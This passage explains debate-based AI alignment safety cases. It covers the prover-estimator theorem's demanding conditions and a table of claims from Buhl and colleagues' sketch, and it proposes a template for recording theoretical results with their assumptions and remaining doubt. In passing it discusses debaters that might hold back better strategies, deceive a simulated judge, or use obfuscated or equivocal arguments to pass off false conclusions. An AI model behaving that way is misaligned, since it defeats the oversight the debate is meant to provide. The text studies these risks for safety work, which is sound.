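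The conditions are strict even in a small case. Suppose every claim depends on a majority of three subclaims and there are five levels, so that $\rho^{d+1}$ is 64. For the theorem to guarantee that Alice is right more than 95% of the time, the assumptions about her knowledge and about stability may each fail on at most 1 question in 6,400. Each player's reward must also be within 1/6,400 of the best achievable, where the reward for a single round can be as high as 1. Ignoring constants, the formula's limit on Bob's effort is then more than a trillion operations per bit of the question, and he may consult Alice in each operation. Bob may need far less in practice, but "comparable" effort in the theorem means comparable by the standards of complexity theory.

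### Theorems and experiments in the debate safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows where such a theorem would fit in a safety case. The hypothetical system is a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, then the company resets the datacentre. Debate training continues while the agent is in use. The table lists the support the sketch offers for its main claims.

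| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Debaters with feasible computing power can play the game nearly perfectly | Proof |
| Training has settled down | Observation of diminishing returns |
| Training can find the best strategies in a realistic time | Weak theoretical evidence from simpler games |
| The debaters are not avoiding strategies that would earn more | No known method yet |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive debate | Proof |
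| An exhaustive debate finds the truth | Theoretical arguments |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates |
| A simulated judge matches the human ones | Tests of whether it is capable of deception |
| Small errors in the subclaims do not change the conclusion | Blank |
| Errors stay rare during use | Checks that continued training is set up correctly |
| The remaining errors cannot cause a disaster | Limits on what the agent can do |

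An exhaustive debate would follow every possible argument and counterargument, with a judge deciding each branch. It is far too large to run, so Buhl and colleagues use it as a standard that the real debate should match.

The prover-estimator theorem is meant to supply both proofs, but it relies on claims elsewhere in the table. It assumes stability, for which the sketch has no evidence, and near-optimal play, which nobody can yet verify. Prover-estimator debate also brings back the risk that a debater might use one word in different senses in different subclaims, so that each looks true but the conclusion is false. Cross-examination can expose this trick, but the protocol does not include it.

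The theorem has changed since the sketch appeared. An earlier preprint of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the authors found the error, and the July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim separately. A safety case that cited the preprint would have needed a new proof and a new check that its arguments were stable under the corrected definition.

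### A template for one entry

An entry for a cross-check should let a reviewer see what each result covers without reading the proofs. It needs the claim, the assumptions of each model, the type of each result, the shared assumptions, the tests that cover them and the remaining doubt. Here is one for debate:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | After training, the agent answers more than 95% of research questions correctly |
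| Model 1 | Recursive debate; unlimited computing power. Original proof: correct answers win |
| Model 2 | The same protocol; feasible computing power; factoring is hard. Counterexample: obfuscated arguments |
| Model 3 | Doubly-efficient debate; feasible computing power; fully written arguments. Fresh proof for a changed protocol |
| Model 4 | Prover-estimator debate; feasible computing power; stable arguments whose subclaims the prover can answer. Fresh proof for a changed protocol (July 2026 version) |
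| Shared assumptions | Human judgements of the final pieces are correct; the debaters play nearly their best; questions in use resemble those in training |
| Tests | Trial debates on questions with known answers; extra training of one debater against a fixed opponent, to look for unused strategies; continued debate on the agent's work during use |
| Remaining doubt | Uncertain: no reliable test for unused strategies and no evidence of stability |

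Stating the type of each result keeps readers from judging the claim by how many rows support it. Models 1 and 2 describe the same protocol, and the claim fails in the more realistic one. Models 3 and 4 describe other protocols, so their proofs do not establish the claim for the original. Although three of the four results are proofs, a company that used prover-estimator debate could rely only on the last proof.

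The remaining doubt is not quantified because nobody has a sound basis for a number. A rough calculation still shows that the shared assumptions need work. If an assessor gave each of the three a probability of 90% and treated them as independent, the doubt could be as high as 27% even if every proof were perfect. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch.

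The entry also needs a date, an owner and a list of events that reopen it, such as a corrected theorem, a new training method or a failed trial debate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on AI alignment safety cases for paying too little attention to hazards throughout a system's life. In the debate case, the correction to the definition of stability would have reopened the entry even if the company had not changed its system.
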